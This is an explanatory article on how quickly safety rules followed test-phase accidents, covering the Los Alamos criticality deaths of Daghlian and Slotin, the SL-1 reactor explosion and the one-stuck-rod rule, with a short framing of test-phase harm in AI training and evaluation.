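# Safety rules that followed test-phase accidents, and how quickly they came

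## What is a test-phase accident, and how is the speed of a safety rule measured?

A test-phase accident is a harmful event during a technology's experiments, trials, training or evaluation, before it enters routine use. Engineers, doctors and regulators sometimes trace a well-known safety rule to one such accident. In four cases, three American and one British, an accident led to a rule, or people believe it did.

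In 1945 and 1946, physicists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, surrounded a plutonium sphere by hand with material that brought it closer to a chain reaction. In two accidents with the same sphere, the man doing the work received a fatal dose of radiation. The laboratory then banned such work by hand and moved its operators a quarter of a mile from the apparatus. *A History of Critical Experiments at Pajarito Site* (Paxton, 1983) attributes this change to the second death.

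On 3 January 1961, a power surge followed by a steam explosion killed the three men who were preparing SL-1, a small prototype reactor in Idaho, for start-up. *Accident Consequences*, a post on the nuclear power blog Atomic Insights, credits the analysis of that accident with the one-stuck-rod rule, which says a reactor must be able to shut down, and stay shut down, with its most effective control rod fully withdrawn.

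On 27 January 1967, a fire broke out in an Apollo spacecraft during a countdown rehearsal in Florida, killing the three astronauts inside. The rule that people credit to the fire took the form of a redesigned spacecraft.

In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that acts on the immune system, and all six fell gravely ill within hours. European regulators later issued guidance on how to choose and give the first dose of a new drug.

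These cases raise two questions. Did people learn because the accident was survivable, meaning that they and their institutions could still find its cause and change what they did? And could AI developers learn in the same way from an accident while testing an AI system? Eight people died in the four cases, and in each case investigators had wreckage, recordings or witnesses to work with.

### Testing and routine use

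In a test, people seek out conditions that nobody has met before, and sometimes they want to produce the dangerous condition itself. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) therefore lists 22 accidents in plants that processed nuclear material separately from 38 accidents in reactors and critical experiments. Critical experiments bring nuclear material to the point where a chain reaction just sustains itself. Experimenters expect to reach that point, but plant workers must never reach it, so the review holds that lessons from the experiments do not carry over directly to the plants. NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, on the Apollo fire, similarly notes that many pre-launch tests involve doing something for the first time, so faults in equipment and procedures are likely to turn up.

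There is more routine use than testing, so one can count accidents over time to see whether people learned from them. McLaughlin and colleagues found no accident in nuclear processing plants for about the first decade, then roughly one a year in both the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and about one every ten years from the mid-1960s. That tenfold drop is decent evidence that people learned. Each of the four cases here involves only one accident, or two at Los Alamos, so the only way to establish what people learned is to follow the documents and their dates.

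The SL-1 accident is a borderline case under this definition. McLaughlin and colleagues class the SL-1 as a working reactor, and it had run for about two years before the accident. But their class also includes Godiva, a Los Alamos machine built to produce short bursts of neutrons for experiments, so "working" does not mean "in routine use". The SL-1 stood at the National Reactor Testing Station, and General Electric, its operator's successor on the site, described it in *Additional Analysis of the SL-1 Excursion* (1962) as a plant that had completed many hours of testing. The accident counts as a test-phase case if the whole life of a prototype counts as a test. However, the men who died were reassembling the control rod drives after maintenance, not running an experiment, and crews also do this job on reactors in ordinary service.

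In AI, the test phase has two parts, training and evaluation. In training, developers adjust the millions or billions of numbers inside a model to bring its outputs closer to what they want. In reinforcement learning, one form of training, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the developers' software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In an evaluation, developers or outside testers give a model a set of tasks to find out what it can do, or what it does under given conditions. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. These actions can reach computers outside the test, so an agent can cause harm during training or evaluation. Such harm counts as a test-phase accident. The term excludes harm by a product that customers already use, although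 the distinction is less clear when developers go on training and evaluating a model after its release.

### Four dates for every case

How long a rule took depends on which event is chosen as the end point. For each accident there are four dates to find.

The stop order is the first instruction to halt the activity that caused the accident. It can come within hours, since whoever gives it needs to know only that something went wrong.

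The official finding of cause comes when a body with the authority to investigate records what happened. This date is easy to get wrong. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, retold the Los Alamos accidents in the format of a modern incident report and concluded that management had been negligent. A hurried reader could mistake that conclusion for a finding made in 1946, but Malenfant wrote it fifty years later. The only document from the time that he reprints is an eyewitness's memorandum of 28 May 1946, a week after the second accident. It recommends remote control "wherever feasible", among other measures, but a witness's recommendations are neither an official finding nor a rule.

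The date of the written rule is the day someone with the authority to do so adopted a text that tells people what they must or should do from then on. Proposals don't count, such as the recommendations for the design and operation of future reactors with which General Electric closed its study of the SL-1 in November 1962. These were a contractor's advice to the Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency that had paid for the work.

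The last date is the day the rule takes effect. For a law, this is the day it comes into force, and for a working practice, the day people begin to work that way. For hardware, it is the day the changed machine goes into service, which for Apollo means the day it flies, because a better hatch protects nobody while it is only a drawing. Los Alamos banned hand work after the accident of May 1946, but according to Paxton, remote operations did not begin until April 1947.

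Rule lag is the number of days from an accident until a rule addressing it takes effect. The four dates can fall in a different order from the one given above. A laboratory may change its practice before anyone has established the cause, and a practice may exist for years before anyone writes it down.

Much depends on the choice. In an invented example, a firm is testing a cargo drone on 1 March 2010 when a rotor blade breaks and injures a technician standing beside it.

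| Date | Event | Days after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2010 | The head of testing grounds the drone | 0 |
| 15 March 2010 | The firm resumes tests, with all staff behind a barrier | 14 |
| 29 June 2010 | Government investigators report the cause | 120 |
| 1 December 2010 | A trade association recommends barriers to its members | 275 |
| 1 March 2012 | The aviation authority adopts a regulation that requires barriers | 731 |
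| 1 January 2013 | The regulation takes effect | 1,037 |

The firm responded on the same day with a stop order, but that does not end the rule lag, because the order only halts the work and contains no instructions for doing it safely. The lag is 14 days for the firm's own practice and 1,037 days for a duty on every firm that tests drones to put up a barrier. A figure for rule lag therefore means little unless the kind of rule is given with it.

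### How strong is the rule?

Four grades are enough to classify the responses in these cases, from weakest to strongest. A stop order halts the work, and its effect ends when the work resumes. Local practice changes how one site or firm works. Voluntary guidance can reach a whole profession or industry, but anyone may ignore it without penalty. A binding rule is one that a regulator, court or employer can enforce.

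Because the ladder includes employers, we need to state a rule's reach as well as its strength. A laboratory's written practice binds its staff as firmly as a law would if the laboratory can discipline or dismiss people who depart from it, but it has no force at other laboratories. According to Paxton, Los Alamos after 1946 allowed no critical experiment without a detailed procedure that management had reviewed and approved. In October 1958, more than twelve years after Los Alamos had banned work by hand, an unshielded assembly of uranium and heavy water went out of control at an institute in Vinca, Yugoslavia, with six people in the room. McLaughlin and colleagues record that all six received heavy doses and one died.

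A rule can also be in force without being obeyed. In 1965 the safety report for a test reactor at Mol, Belgium, already forbade moving a manual control rod in the core without first emptying the vessel. The operator overlooked the rule and ordered a technician to move two rods with the vessel full, and the technician lost a foot to radiation. Raemer Schreiber, the physicist who wrote the memorandum of May 1946, had similar doubts about rules within a week of the accident he had witnessed. In the text that Malenfant reprints, he warned that new rules would not prevent more accidents, since the experimenters had nominally complied with the old ones. Rule lag measures how fast an institution changes its rules, and separate evidence is needed to show whether anyone is safer afterwards.

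### Did the accident produce the rule?

A rule that comes after an accident may have other causes. Three tests help to tell.

The rule must not have existed before the accident. American guidance on nuclear processing plants fails this test. The first edition of the *Nuclear Safety Guide* dates from 1957, while the first accident in an American processing plant on the list that McLaughlin and colleagues compiled happened at Oak Ridge in June 1958. People from the critical-experiment laboratories, who knew the danger at first hand, had started work on guidance for the plants on their own initiative. Someone who knew only about the Oak Ridge accident, the several others over the next six years, and the national standards of the mid-1960s might wrongly conclude that the accidents had prompted the first guidance.

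The rule must also have been drafted after the accident, and its publication date can be misleading about this. If the aviation authority in the drone example had circulated a draft in 2009, the broken rotor may have sped up the regulation or made it stricter, but did not prompt it.

Finally, the people who made the rule must have named the accident in the rule's preamble, the minutes of a committee or the explanation that accompanied the text. What is Nuclear, in *The SL-1 disaster*, lists among the accident's lessons that one control rod should never be enough to start up a reactor that is shut down, and Atomic Insights makes a similar claim. Both are websites looking back over decades, so they are good evidence of the accident's reputation among people who know reactors, but much weaker evidence of what a committee considered in the 1960s. The preface of General Electric's report is better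 evidence, because its writers stated at the time that their recommendations arose from the accident.

A rule that passes all three tests might still have come without the accident, a few years later and for some other reason. The tests only exclude cases in which crediting the accident with the rule is plainly wrong.

### The nuclear terms

Understanding two of the four cases requires some reactor physics. When a nucleus of uranium or plutonium splits (fission), it releases neutrons, which can split further nuclei; a sequence of such fissions is a chain reaction. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of fission neutrons that one neutron produces during its life in the system. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out; if *k* equals 1, it just sustains itself and the system is critical; and if *k* is above 1, it grows. Reactors are controllable because a small fraction of the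 neutrons emerge seconds to minutes after the fission. Just above *k* = 1, the reaction needs these delayed neutrons to grow, so it grows slowly enough for an operator to act. A system is prompt critical when the neutrons released at the instant of fission are enough to sustain the reaction on their own. Power then rises within milliseconds, in proportion to *e*^(*t*/*T*), where *t* is the time and *T* is the period, the time in which power multiplies by about 2.7. McLaughlin and colleagues put the period in the SL-1 at about 4 milliseconds. At that rate, power would multiply some 22,000 times in 40 milliseconds if nothing slowed it, far too fast for anyone to react. People can change *k* by moving a control rod or a neutron reflector. A control rod contains a material that absorbs neutrons, such as cadmium, so pulling it out raises *k*. A neutron reflector is material around the core that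 scatters escaping neutrons back in, so moving it closer raises *k*. The experimenters at Los Alamos moved reflectors by hand, and their hands and bodies also reflected neutrons.

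## Why did Los Alamos move critical experiments to remote control only after a second death?

The physicists at Los Alamos did these experiments because they needed to know critical masses to design a bomb, and nobody could yet calculate them accurately. A critical mass is the amount of uranium or plutonium that just sustains a chain reaction in a given shape and with a given reflector around it. Robert Serber, who lectured to the laboratory's first recruits in 1943, warned that the estimates were uncertain and that the staff would in the end have to find critical masses by testing (quoted in Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021, *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*).

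What they measured was the neutron multiplication *M*, the number of neutrons an assembly yields for each one that a source supplies. An experimenter put a neutron source in the material, counted neutrons with a detector, added a piece of metal or reflector, and counted again. The rise in the count gave *M*, which depends on the multiplication factor *k*:

*M* = 1 / (1 − *k*)

At *k* = 0.9, *M* is 10, and at *k* = 0.99 it is 100. As the assembly approaches critical, 1/*M* falls towards zero, so an experimenter who plots it after every addition can extend the line to see how much more material it will take to reach critical, and stop before that point.

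Working by hand suited the way uranium and plutonium reached Los Alamos, which was in batches from late 1944. The experimenters repeated their measurements with each new batch and with several kinds of reflector. By hand, they could restack blocks in any arrangement straight away, while a machine could make only the movements its designers had planned. Some assemblies had a lift and an automatic shutdown that acted when the neutron count passed a set level, and others had no safety device, but the experimenters stayed in the room with both kinds.

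### Warnings before the first death

Shortly before the first atomic test, in July 1945, Robert Wilson, a research division leader at the laboratory, watched a colleague stack cubes of uranium hydride on a wooden table beside a single neutron counter. Wilson noticed that the counter wasn't working because its voltage supply had burnt out. When the counter came back on, it lit up at once, and by his account a few more cubes would have taken the stack past critical. He complained furiously to the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, but had to leave for the test site the next day and did not pursue the matter. Wilson later believed that he might have saved two lives by pursuing it, according to *May 21, 1946* (2014) in the American Physical Society's APS News.

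By then two experiments had gone wrong. In the Dragon experiment, physicists dropped a slug of uranium hydride through a hole in a stack of the same material, making the stack prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second as the slug fell through. They steadily increased the size of the bursts until the last one, on 11 February 1945, produced about 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions and made the hydride cubes blister and swell. Nobody received any radiation. On 6 June, experimenters placed 35.4 kg of uranium in a plastic box inside a tank and let in water to act as a reflector. Water leaked into the box and got in among the uranium, and the assembly went critical before the water had covered the box. The assembly had no quick shutdown device, and the drain valve was 15 feet from the inlet valve. Three people received radiation doses that did them no recorded harm, and the laboratory used the uranium again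 three days later.

Malenfant concluded in 1996 that three accidents before Slotin's had shown the need for controls that management then failed to introduce: effective safety devices, requirements to make experiments reproducible, and suitable written procedures. He also found the records deficient. But his list of accidents is doubtful. Besides Daghlian's, he counted two oversized Dragon bursts from about July 1945, and he left out the accident with the leaking box. McLaughlin and colleagues and Hutchinson and colleagues both date the Dragon burst to February and the leaking-box accident to June, and they describe the February burst as the Dragon's last. On either list, the laboratory had two warnings before the first fatal accident.

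According to Hutchinson and colleagues, nobody at the time regarded the February or June event as a criticality accident, and the laboratory recorded Daghlian's as the first. The June accident hurt nobody and the uranium was back in use within days, so it may well have seemed like a normal problem in difficult work.

### The first death

On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking 4.4 kg tungsten carbide bricks as a reflector around a 6.2 kg plutonium sphere made of two nickel-coated halves. The only other person there was an Army guard, about 12 feet away, who had no part in the experiment. As Daghlian moved the final brick over the assembly, he saw from the neutron counters that adding it would take the assembly past critical. He drew back his hand, but the brick slipped and fell onto the middle of the stack. The extra reflection made the assembly prompt critical.

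Daghlian pushed the brick off and then unstacked the rest. The burst amounted to about 10¹⁶ fissions. McLaughlin and colleagues put his dose at 510 rem and the guard's at about 50. The rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm, and several hundred at once can kill. Daghlian died 28 days later according to McLaughlin and colleagues, or within 25 days according to APS News.

The laboratory responded by forbidding anyone to carry out a hazardous experiment alone, the only new procedure that Malenfant credits to the accident. Six weeks after the accident, on 2 October, physicists ran the assembly again to work out what dose Daghlian had received. They deliberately took it above critical but kept it below prompt critical. Hugh Paxton, who led the critical experiments group from 1949 to 1975, wrote in *Thirty-Five Years at Pajarito Canyon Site* (1981) that his predecessors still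 manipulated "urgently required" assemblies by hand. In April 1946 the group moved from the laboratory's Omega site to the more isolated Pajarito Canyon, but the experimenters still stood beside the apparatus.

Hutchinson and colleagues defend the experimenters by pointing out that thousands of soldiers were dying every day in the war. This defense fits the accidents of February and June better than the two fatal ones. Japan had announced its surrender about a week before the first, Daghlian's, and the war had been over for months by the second, in May 1946.

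### The second death

Louis Slotin led the group in 1946. He wanted to go back to teaching, but according to the National Park Service's *Slotin Building*, he had to stay at Los Alamos to train his replacements. He was known for handling critical assemblies casually, and the physicist Enrico Fermi had told him he would be "dead within a year" if he kept doing so.

On the afternoon of 21 May 1946, 273 days after Daghlian's accident, Raemer Schreiber and a colleague were in Slotin's laboratory to check bomb parts for that summer's nuclear tests in the Pacific. Schreiber described how the experiment came about in a memorandum that Malenfant reprints. A physicist named Graves, who was going to run experiments while Slotin was away, asked for a demonstration. Slotin first said he lacked the materials, then remembered the plutonium cores that had arrived that morning and offered to do it "in about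 two minutes" once Schreiber had finished counting. Schreiber joked that he would leave if it was going to be that quick, but would stay if Slotin took half an hour. He stayed, working on the bomb parts some distance from Slotin's table.

Slotin used the core that had killed Daghlian, this time with a beryllium reflector. The core sat in one beryllium half-shell, and he lowered a second over it with his left thumb in a hole at the top. One edge of the upper shell touched the lower one, and the opposite edge rested on the tip of a screwdriver. Two or three minutes after he began, the upper shell slipped and closed the gap.

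Schreiber turned at a noise or a sudden movement, saw a blue flash around the beryllium and felt a wave of heat. In the same instant Slotin flipped off the upper shell, stopping the reaction. The fissions, about 3 × 10¹⁵ in all and a third as many as in Daghlian's accident, released roughly enough energy to bring a large cup of water to the boil. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the eight people present received 2100, 360, 250, 160, 110, 65, 47 and 37 rem. Slotin received the highest dose and died nine days later.

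Accounts differ on what precautions Slotin had taken. Schreiber wrote that Slotin had put in wedges to catch the upper shell if it slipped, and that they failed. APS News reports that Slotin preferred to remove such spacers and rely on the screwdriver. Schreiber was in the room but admitted that he had not been watching closely.

Slotin had seven people with him, so he was not breaking the rule against working alone. The rule could not have saved him, because in both accidents a piece of reflector slipped from someone's hand and the burst was over almost at once, before a companion could act. A companion could have helped only by objecting beforehand. Schreiber wrote that nearly everyone there knew enough about critical assemblies to protest, but nobody had. Having other people present also meant that more people received a dose, one besides Daghlian in August and seven besides Slotin in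 May.

The laboratory's reasons for doing so little after the first death can only be inferred. Daghlian had joined as a graduate student and was working alone at night, so the laboratory could blame the circumstances, which a ban on working alone would address. Slotin's accident was harder to explain that way. He led the group and his colleagues trusted his ability and judgement, but he let a reflector slip in front of them in the middle of the afternoon. Malenfant likewise regarded Slotin's accident as the one that did most to show that the laboratory had to act on its lessons.

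### From a ban to a remote laboratory

The laboratory's Deputy Director suspended all assembly by hand until the laboratory had a place to do it by remote control. Malenfant does not date this order, but the inquiry began quickly. By Friday 24 May, three days after the accident, Schreiber had received a request for a written account. When he delivered it on 28 May, he did not know what safety recommendations would follow, which suggests that the laboratory had not yet settled on a lasting rule.

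Schreiber favoured remote control but had a serious reservation. The neutrons had multiplied too fast for any automatic device he had seen at Los Alamos to stop them. Slotin had stopped them by throwing off the shell. With nobody at the table, Schreiber thought, the burst might have grown into a real explosion and hurt people even behind shielding walls. Moving the operators away would therefore be safe only if the apparatus could pull itself apart quickly and without fail.

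He took charge of the group that September and decades later wrote the account of its guidelines that Paxton printed. The designers chose to protect operators with distance rather than heavy walls, and to build machines with a few simple movements rather than try to match the dexterity of a human hand. They relied on gravity, which they considered the most reliable mechanism, to separate the parts in an emergency.

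The new laboratory in Pajarito Canyon was called Kiva, after the ceremonial chambers of the Pueblo peoples. Its control room was in an existing shack a quarter of a mile away, and nobody could come closer than that while an assembly was running. The first measurements there, in April 1947, stayed below critical and were made to find out how people could safely store, carry and put together nuclear weapon parts. The first assembly that Paxton records as going critical at Kiva was Topsy, a core of enriched uranium inside a thick layer of natural uranium, eighteen months later, or about October 1948.

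Remote operation began in April 1947, which was 315 to 344 days after Slotin's accident and 588 to 617 days after Daghlian's, depending on the day. The first critical assembly by remote control came about 29 months after Slotin's accident. The laboratory's rule applied only to its own staff, though Hutchinson and colleagues trace its lessons into a later American standard for critical experiments.

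Schreiber, who was in the room during Slotin's accident, attributed the ban on hand work to the two fatal accidents, but the plan for a remote laboratory may have been older. According to Paxton, the second accident increased "the urgency of need" for such a facility, and Pajarito Canyon "remained" the favoured location. This wording suggests that physicists at Los Alamos had wanted a remote laboratory before Slotin's accident, and that his death got it built sooner. But Paxton relied on others for the years before 1949, so his choice of words is weak evidence of what people were planning in 1946.

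### What people still did by hand

The ban covered direct handling of uranium or plutonium that could lead to a critical arrangement, whether planned or accidental. Hutchinson and colleagues describe the protocol that grew from it: an experiment had to be remote unless it could become critical only if several unlikely, independent accidents happened at once. People could still work by hand with quantities well below critical, and they had to assemble the remote experiments before withdrawing to the control room.

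The ban on handling uranium and plutonium also had a gap, because it did not obviously cover control rods, which contain no nuclear fuel. In December 1949 an operator at Los Alamos was testing two new control rods in a small reactor fuelled with uranium solution, lifting them by hand and timing their fall. Lifting one was safe because the other kept the reactor below critical. After several such tests he lifted both together, and the reactor went slightly past prompt critical. He did not notice at first, since every instrument except a thermometer was off. He received a small dose of 2.5 rad.

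### Did the distance protect anyone?

In his 1999 foreword to the review by McLaughlin and colleagues, Paxton recalled that the person at the controls during the first accidental burst at Pajarito cried out "a disaster!" Neither that burst nor the later ones affected the operators, who were a quarter of a mile from the assembly. The review describes seven accidental bursts in remote experiments at Los Alamos, but Paxton gave the number as eight in his 1981 history.

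| Date | Assembly | What went wrong | Fissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 1951 | Two uranium masses in a water tank | The emergency withdrawal swung them closer together | 1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 18 April 1952 | Stack of uranium plates | Two people made the same error in calculation | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3 February 1954 | Lady Godiva, a bare uranium sphere | An operator set a control rod wrongly | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ |
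| 3 July 1956 | Uranium foils between graphite slabs | The two halves came together too fast | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 12 February 1957 | Lady Godiva | Material nearby reflected more neutrons than expected | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 17 June 1960 | Uranium ring in graphite | It went critical before it was fully assembled | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 11 December 1962 | Uranium and graphite cylinder | The crew wrongly believed that someone had tested it the day before | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

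All seven bursts were larger than either of the fatal ones, and anyone with their hands on the apparatus would very probably have died. The burst of 12 February 1957 was forty times the size of Slotin's and had a familiar cause. The experimenters had moved a large mass of graphite and polyethylene close to the sphere to irradiate the material, and it acted as a reflector. The middle of the sphere nearly melted, and the damage was beyond practical repair. The operators received no significant dose.

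The 1951 burst partly bears out Schreiber's fears, since the emergency device itself drove the assembly past prompt critical. In 1952 the crew broke the regulations by not plotting their measurements before going further, and, as Schreiber had warned, new rules on paper did not stop the accident. But the crew's distance from the assembly protected them whether or not they had followed the procedure.

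Physicists attempted things from a quarter of a mile away that they would hardly have tried at arm's length, so the table can't be read as a list of lives saved. They deliberately took Lady Godiva past prompt critical about a thousand times, and Paxton called this the "handsomest payoff of remote control". Better evidence that remote control protected people is that no critical experiment at Los Alamos killed or disabled anyone through radiation in the programme's first 30 years. Hutchinson and colleagues count only one fatal accident of this kind in the United States after the protocol came in. They don't name it, but SL-1 is the only one on the list by McLaughlin and colleagues that fits.

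In the Soviet Union and Russia, experimenters also had machines for remote work, but they still did some of the dangerous steps by hand. On 5 April 1968, at the weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70, two specialists were lowering the upper half of a uranium reflector onto a core, a step their equipment could not do remotely. One worked the hoist while the other guided the reflector with both hands, and both died from the accident that followed. At Sarov on 17 June 1997, an experimenter working alone, against the rules, had copied a dimension wrongly from a 1972 logbook. He was placing a copper half-shell over a uranium core when it dropped onto the assembly, much as Daghlian's brick had done 52 years earlier. He died within three days. Both machines had an automatic emergency drop, which lowered the table as designed each time. This ended the 1968 reaction, though too late to save the two men.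 The 1997 reaction continued for about six and a half days, until a crew took most of the assembly off its stand by remote control.

The remote-control rule at Los Alamos did not extend to the chemical plant, where workers recovered plutonium from waste. Operators there worked beside the tanks, and careful practice, such as limiting how much plutonium a solution contained, was supposed to protect them. During an inventory on 30 December 1958, solids rich in plutonium were washed by mistake into a vessel of dilute solution, and the mixture then went into a tank a metre wide. More than 3 kg of plutonium collected in a layer 203 mm thick, 7 mm short of the thickness at which it would have gone critical. When an operator switched on the stirrer, the moving liquid thickened the middle of the layer and took it past prompt critical within about a second. The operator, who was looking into the tank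 through a sight glass, received about 12,000 rem and died 36 hours later.

The laboratory's criticality safety committee had reviewed the plutonium area about a month before the death. It already had plans to replace the large tanks with pipes too narrow for such a build-up, and it had judged the existing controls good enough for the six to eight months the change would take. After the death, the laboratory installed the pipes within about six weeks, before restarting the plant.

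## What is the one-stuck-rod rule, and did the SL-1 accident create it?

Los Alamos protected its experimenters by moving them away from assemblies that could run out of control. The one-stuck-rod rule instead applies to the reactor itself, which must stay shut down even with any one control rod out. In SL-1, removing one particular rod was enough to restart the reactor, and a crew member pulled that rod out by hand.

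### A small core with one powerful rod

The SL-1 was a prototype for the nuclear plants the US Army wanted, which had to be small enough to ship to remote places such as Arctic radar stations. Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, designed it to produce 3 megawatts of heat, enough for 200 kilowatts of electricity and some heating. Argonne first took the reactor critical in August 1958. Combustion Engineering, a private contractor, took over in February 1959 and ran it with military crews.

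Argonne built the core with room for 59 fuel assemblies and nine control rods. Early tests showed that 40 assemblies and five rods would deliver the intended power for three years, so the designers left the other places empty. One of the five rods stood in the center of the core, where neutrons are most plentiful. In *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* (1962), Captain A. Nelson Tardiff of the Atomic Energy Commission traced the central rod's "abnormally large reactivity worth" to this effort to keep the core small. A rod's worth is how much *k*, the multiplication factor, rises when the rod goes from fully in to fully out.

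With the other four rods fully in, raising the central rod alone could make the SL-1 critical. This took 19.2 inches of travel early in the core's life, 16.1 inches by February 1960, and 14.3 inches by September. Argonne had seen the effect in its first experiments, when a cluster of just 16 assemblies went critical with the central rod about 14.5 inches out and the side rods fully in. The Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961), the investigating board's report, confirms that the central rod could have made the reactor critical at any time since start-up.

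The distance shrank because the core was losing boron. Argonne had put boron in the core to absorb neutrons and hold *k* down while the fuel was fresh. The neutrons would gradually use it up as the fuel burned. The designers had meant to mix the boron into the fuel but had difficulty doing so, and instead welded thin strips of aluminium and boron to the sides of the assemblies. The strips bowed between the welds, wedged the assemblies together and corroded. In August 1960, inspectors found large pieces missing, and Combustion Engineering later estimated that nearly a fifth of the boron had gone. That November, the operators slid cadmium strips into two of the empty rod slots, which lowered *k* by about 0.01. According to Tardiff, nobody measured afterwards how far the central rod could rise before the reactor went critical.

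The board estimated that the shutdown margin in December, with all five rods in, was 2% or a little more. An operator who looked only at that figure would have thought the reactor was safely shut down.

### The rods had been sticking

Motors raised and lowered the rods during normal operation. For a quick shutdown, a clutch released them and they fell under their own weight. Tardiff reported that investigators had found about 4,300 rod movements in the operating logs. In 84 of them, a rod fell too slowly, needed a push from the motor, or would not come out. The logs included 33 cases of slow or sticking rods in November and December 1960 alone.

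On 20 and 21 December, the SL-1's supervisors ordered the shifts to run the rods through their full travel to keep them moving. They suspended the exercise the next day for a special power run. When the crew shut the reactor down for maintenance on 23 December, only two of the five rods, including the central one, dropped cleanly. Another fell half an inch and stuck, and the other two did not move. The operators drove those three rods in with the motors. One witness called this worse than usual, although the board found worse days in the logs.

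The witnesses disagreed about the cause. Some believed the bowed boron strips were squeezing the shrouds, the metal channels the rods moved in. Others suspected dirt or the seals around the drive shafts, which had given trouble from the beginning. Crews had also been running the reactor at higher power since November, which meant pulling the rods into a part of the mechanism they had not used before. Combustion Engineering's project manager testified that he knew of no significant difficulty with the rods, and the Commission's headquarters seems not to have known of any either.

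The board, reporting on 10 May 1961, judged that a "prudent operator" would not have kept the reactor running without a thorough review of its condition. It held the contractor directly responsible and said the Commission's own offices shared the responsibility for supervising it. Tardiff noted that the formal inspection teams included no nuclear or reactor engineers, and that the last independent review of the whole plant was in February 1959.

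### The evening of 3 January 1961

During the shutdown, crews had to take the rod drives off the top of the reactor to insert 44 wires into the core, which would measure where its neutrons were. The day shift finished inserting the wires, and at 4 p.m. three servicemen came on duty to put the drives back.

For each rod, one of the men had to screw a lifting tool onto the top of the rod's toothed shaft, raise the shaft, and hold it there with a clamp. He then took off the tool, fitted a washer and a nut, put the tool back on, and lifted again to free the clamp. The written procedure prohibited raising the rod more than four inches but gave no reason. He judged the height by eye, and no mechanical stop kept him from lifting the rod all the way out.

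At 9:01 p.m. an alarm from the SL-1 reached the testing station's fire crews. The central rod had come up about 20 inches, four to six inches past the point where the Commission's investigators later believed the reactor went critical. Atomic Insights puts the peak power at nearly 20,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times the reactor's rating, in a pulse of about 4 milliseconds. Steam bubbles in the water and the heating of the fuel then stopped the reaction, but some of the fuel had already vaporised.

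The crew had earlier pumped the water down to two and a half feet below the reactor vessel's lid. Steam from the core drove the water above the core up through this gap at about 160 feet per second. According to General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962), the water hit the lid with pressures of up to 10,000 pounds per square inch, and the vessel rose some nine feet. It sheared off its pipes and dropped back roughly into place. The force also shot metal plugs out of the lid, and two of them lodged in the ceiling. The blast killed two of the men instantly, and the third died about two hours later from a head wound.

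General Electric estimated that the nuclear surge released 130 megawatt-seconds of energy, about as much as 30 kg of TNT. The board's early estimates had ranged from 50 to 500 megawatt-seconds.

### Why did the rod come out?

Investigators first had to establish that the explosion was nuclear. They found that a gold ring and a screw from a victim's cigarette lighter had become radioactive, which meant neutrons had struck them. Radiation inside the building was so intense that a photographer could stay for only 30 seconds, and workers did not remove the vessel until 29 November 1961. General Electric, which had taken over the recovery in May 1961, found the central rod jammed in its shroud at 20 inches. In July 1962 it concluded that pulling the rod by hand could explain all the significant evidence, and it found no other way of moving the rod that could. Investigators also used the newly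 fitted wires, which had recorded how many neutrons reached different parts of the core.

Idaho National Laboratory, the testing station's successor, gives 26¼ inches in its history of the site. This figure is based on where a collapsing guide tube gripped the rod's extension, so it may describe the rod slightly later in its upward movement than the 20-inch figure does.

The evidence could not reveal why anyone would pull so far. The board thought it extremely improbable that a man had done so by accident, unless the rod had been stuck and suddenly came free while he was heaving at it. There was no direct evidence for this. Witnesses testified that the central rod had never given trouble, though the logs held at least one case in which it had not fallen freely. Ignorance is not a convincing explanation either. Tardiff wrote that training had covered the danger well and that the operators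 knew about it. Idaho National Laboratory's history quotes one operator on what crews had said they would do if the Russians reached their radar station: ["We'd yank it out."]

The board observed that a mechanical restraint or an operating procedure could have prevented the accident by limiting how far or how fast the central rod could move. It also listed better supervision, instruments left switched on, and someone in the control room to watch them. It did not ask for a core in which the central rod mattered less, and it left specific recommendations to the Commission's staff. In its conclusions, it named the missing boron and the sticking rods among the conditions that might have contributed.

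### The rule as a formula

A stop on the rod works only if it is in place when someone pulls. The one-stuck-rod rule makes the pull itself harmless. Take a reactor with *n* control rods, and let *k*ᵢ be the multiplication factor with rod *i* fully out and all the others fully in. The rule requires:

max(*k*₁, *k*₂, …, *k*ₙ) ≤ 1 − *m*

Here *m* is the required margin. If *k*₀ is the multiplication factor with every rod in, and *w* is the worth of the most effective rod, the same condition is *k*₀ + *w* ≤ 1 − *m*. Engineers usually state the margin as reactivity, (*k* − 1)/*k*, which nearly equals *k* − 1 when *k* is close to 1. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Operation* (1993), a training handbook, gives 1 to 5% as the typical requirement and says the margin must exist at all times, even while the reactor is running.

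Two invented cores with five rods each show what the rule adds. Both have the same *k* with all rods in, and in each core the rod worths total 0.09. The required margin is 0.01.

| | Core A | Core B |
|---|---|---|
| *k* with all five rods in | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Worth of each outer rod | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Worth of the central rod | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| *k* with one outer rod out | 0.988 | 0.980 |
| *k* with the central rod out | 0.988 | 1.020 |
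| Highest *k* allowed | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

Core B resembles the SL-1. With all its rods in, it is as far below critical as core A, and it does better than core A if an outer rod sticks. But it goes critical when the central rod is only partly out. To make it pass without changing its rods, the designers would have to lower *k*₀ from 0.97 to 0.94, for instance by adding material that absorbs neutrons. The core would then need new fuel sooner. They could also spread control of the reactor over more rods, which would take up space. Either remedy would have reduced the compactness or core life the Army wanted from the SL-1.

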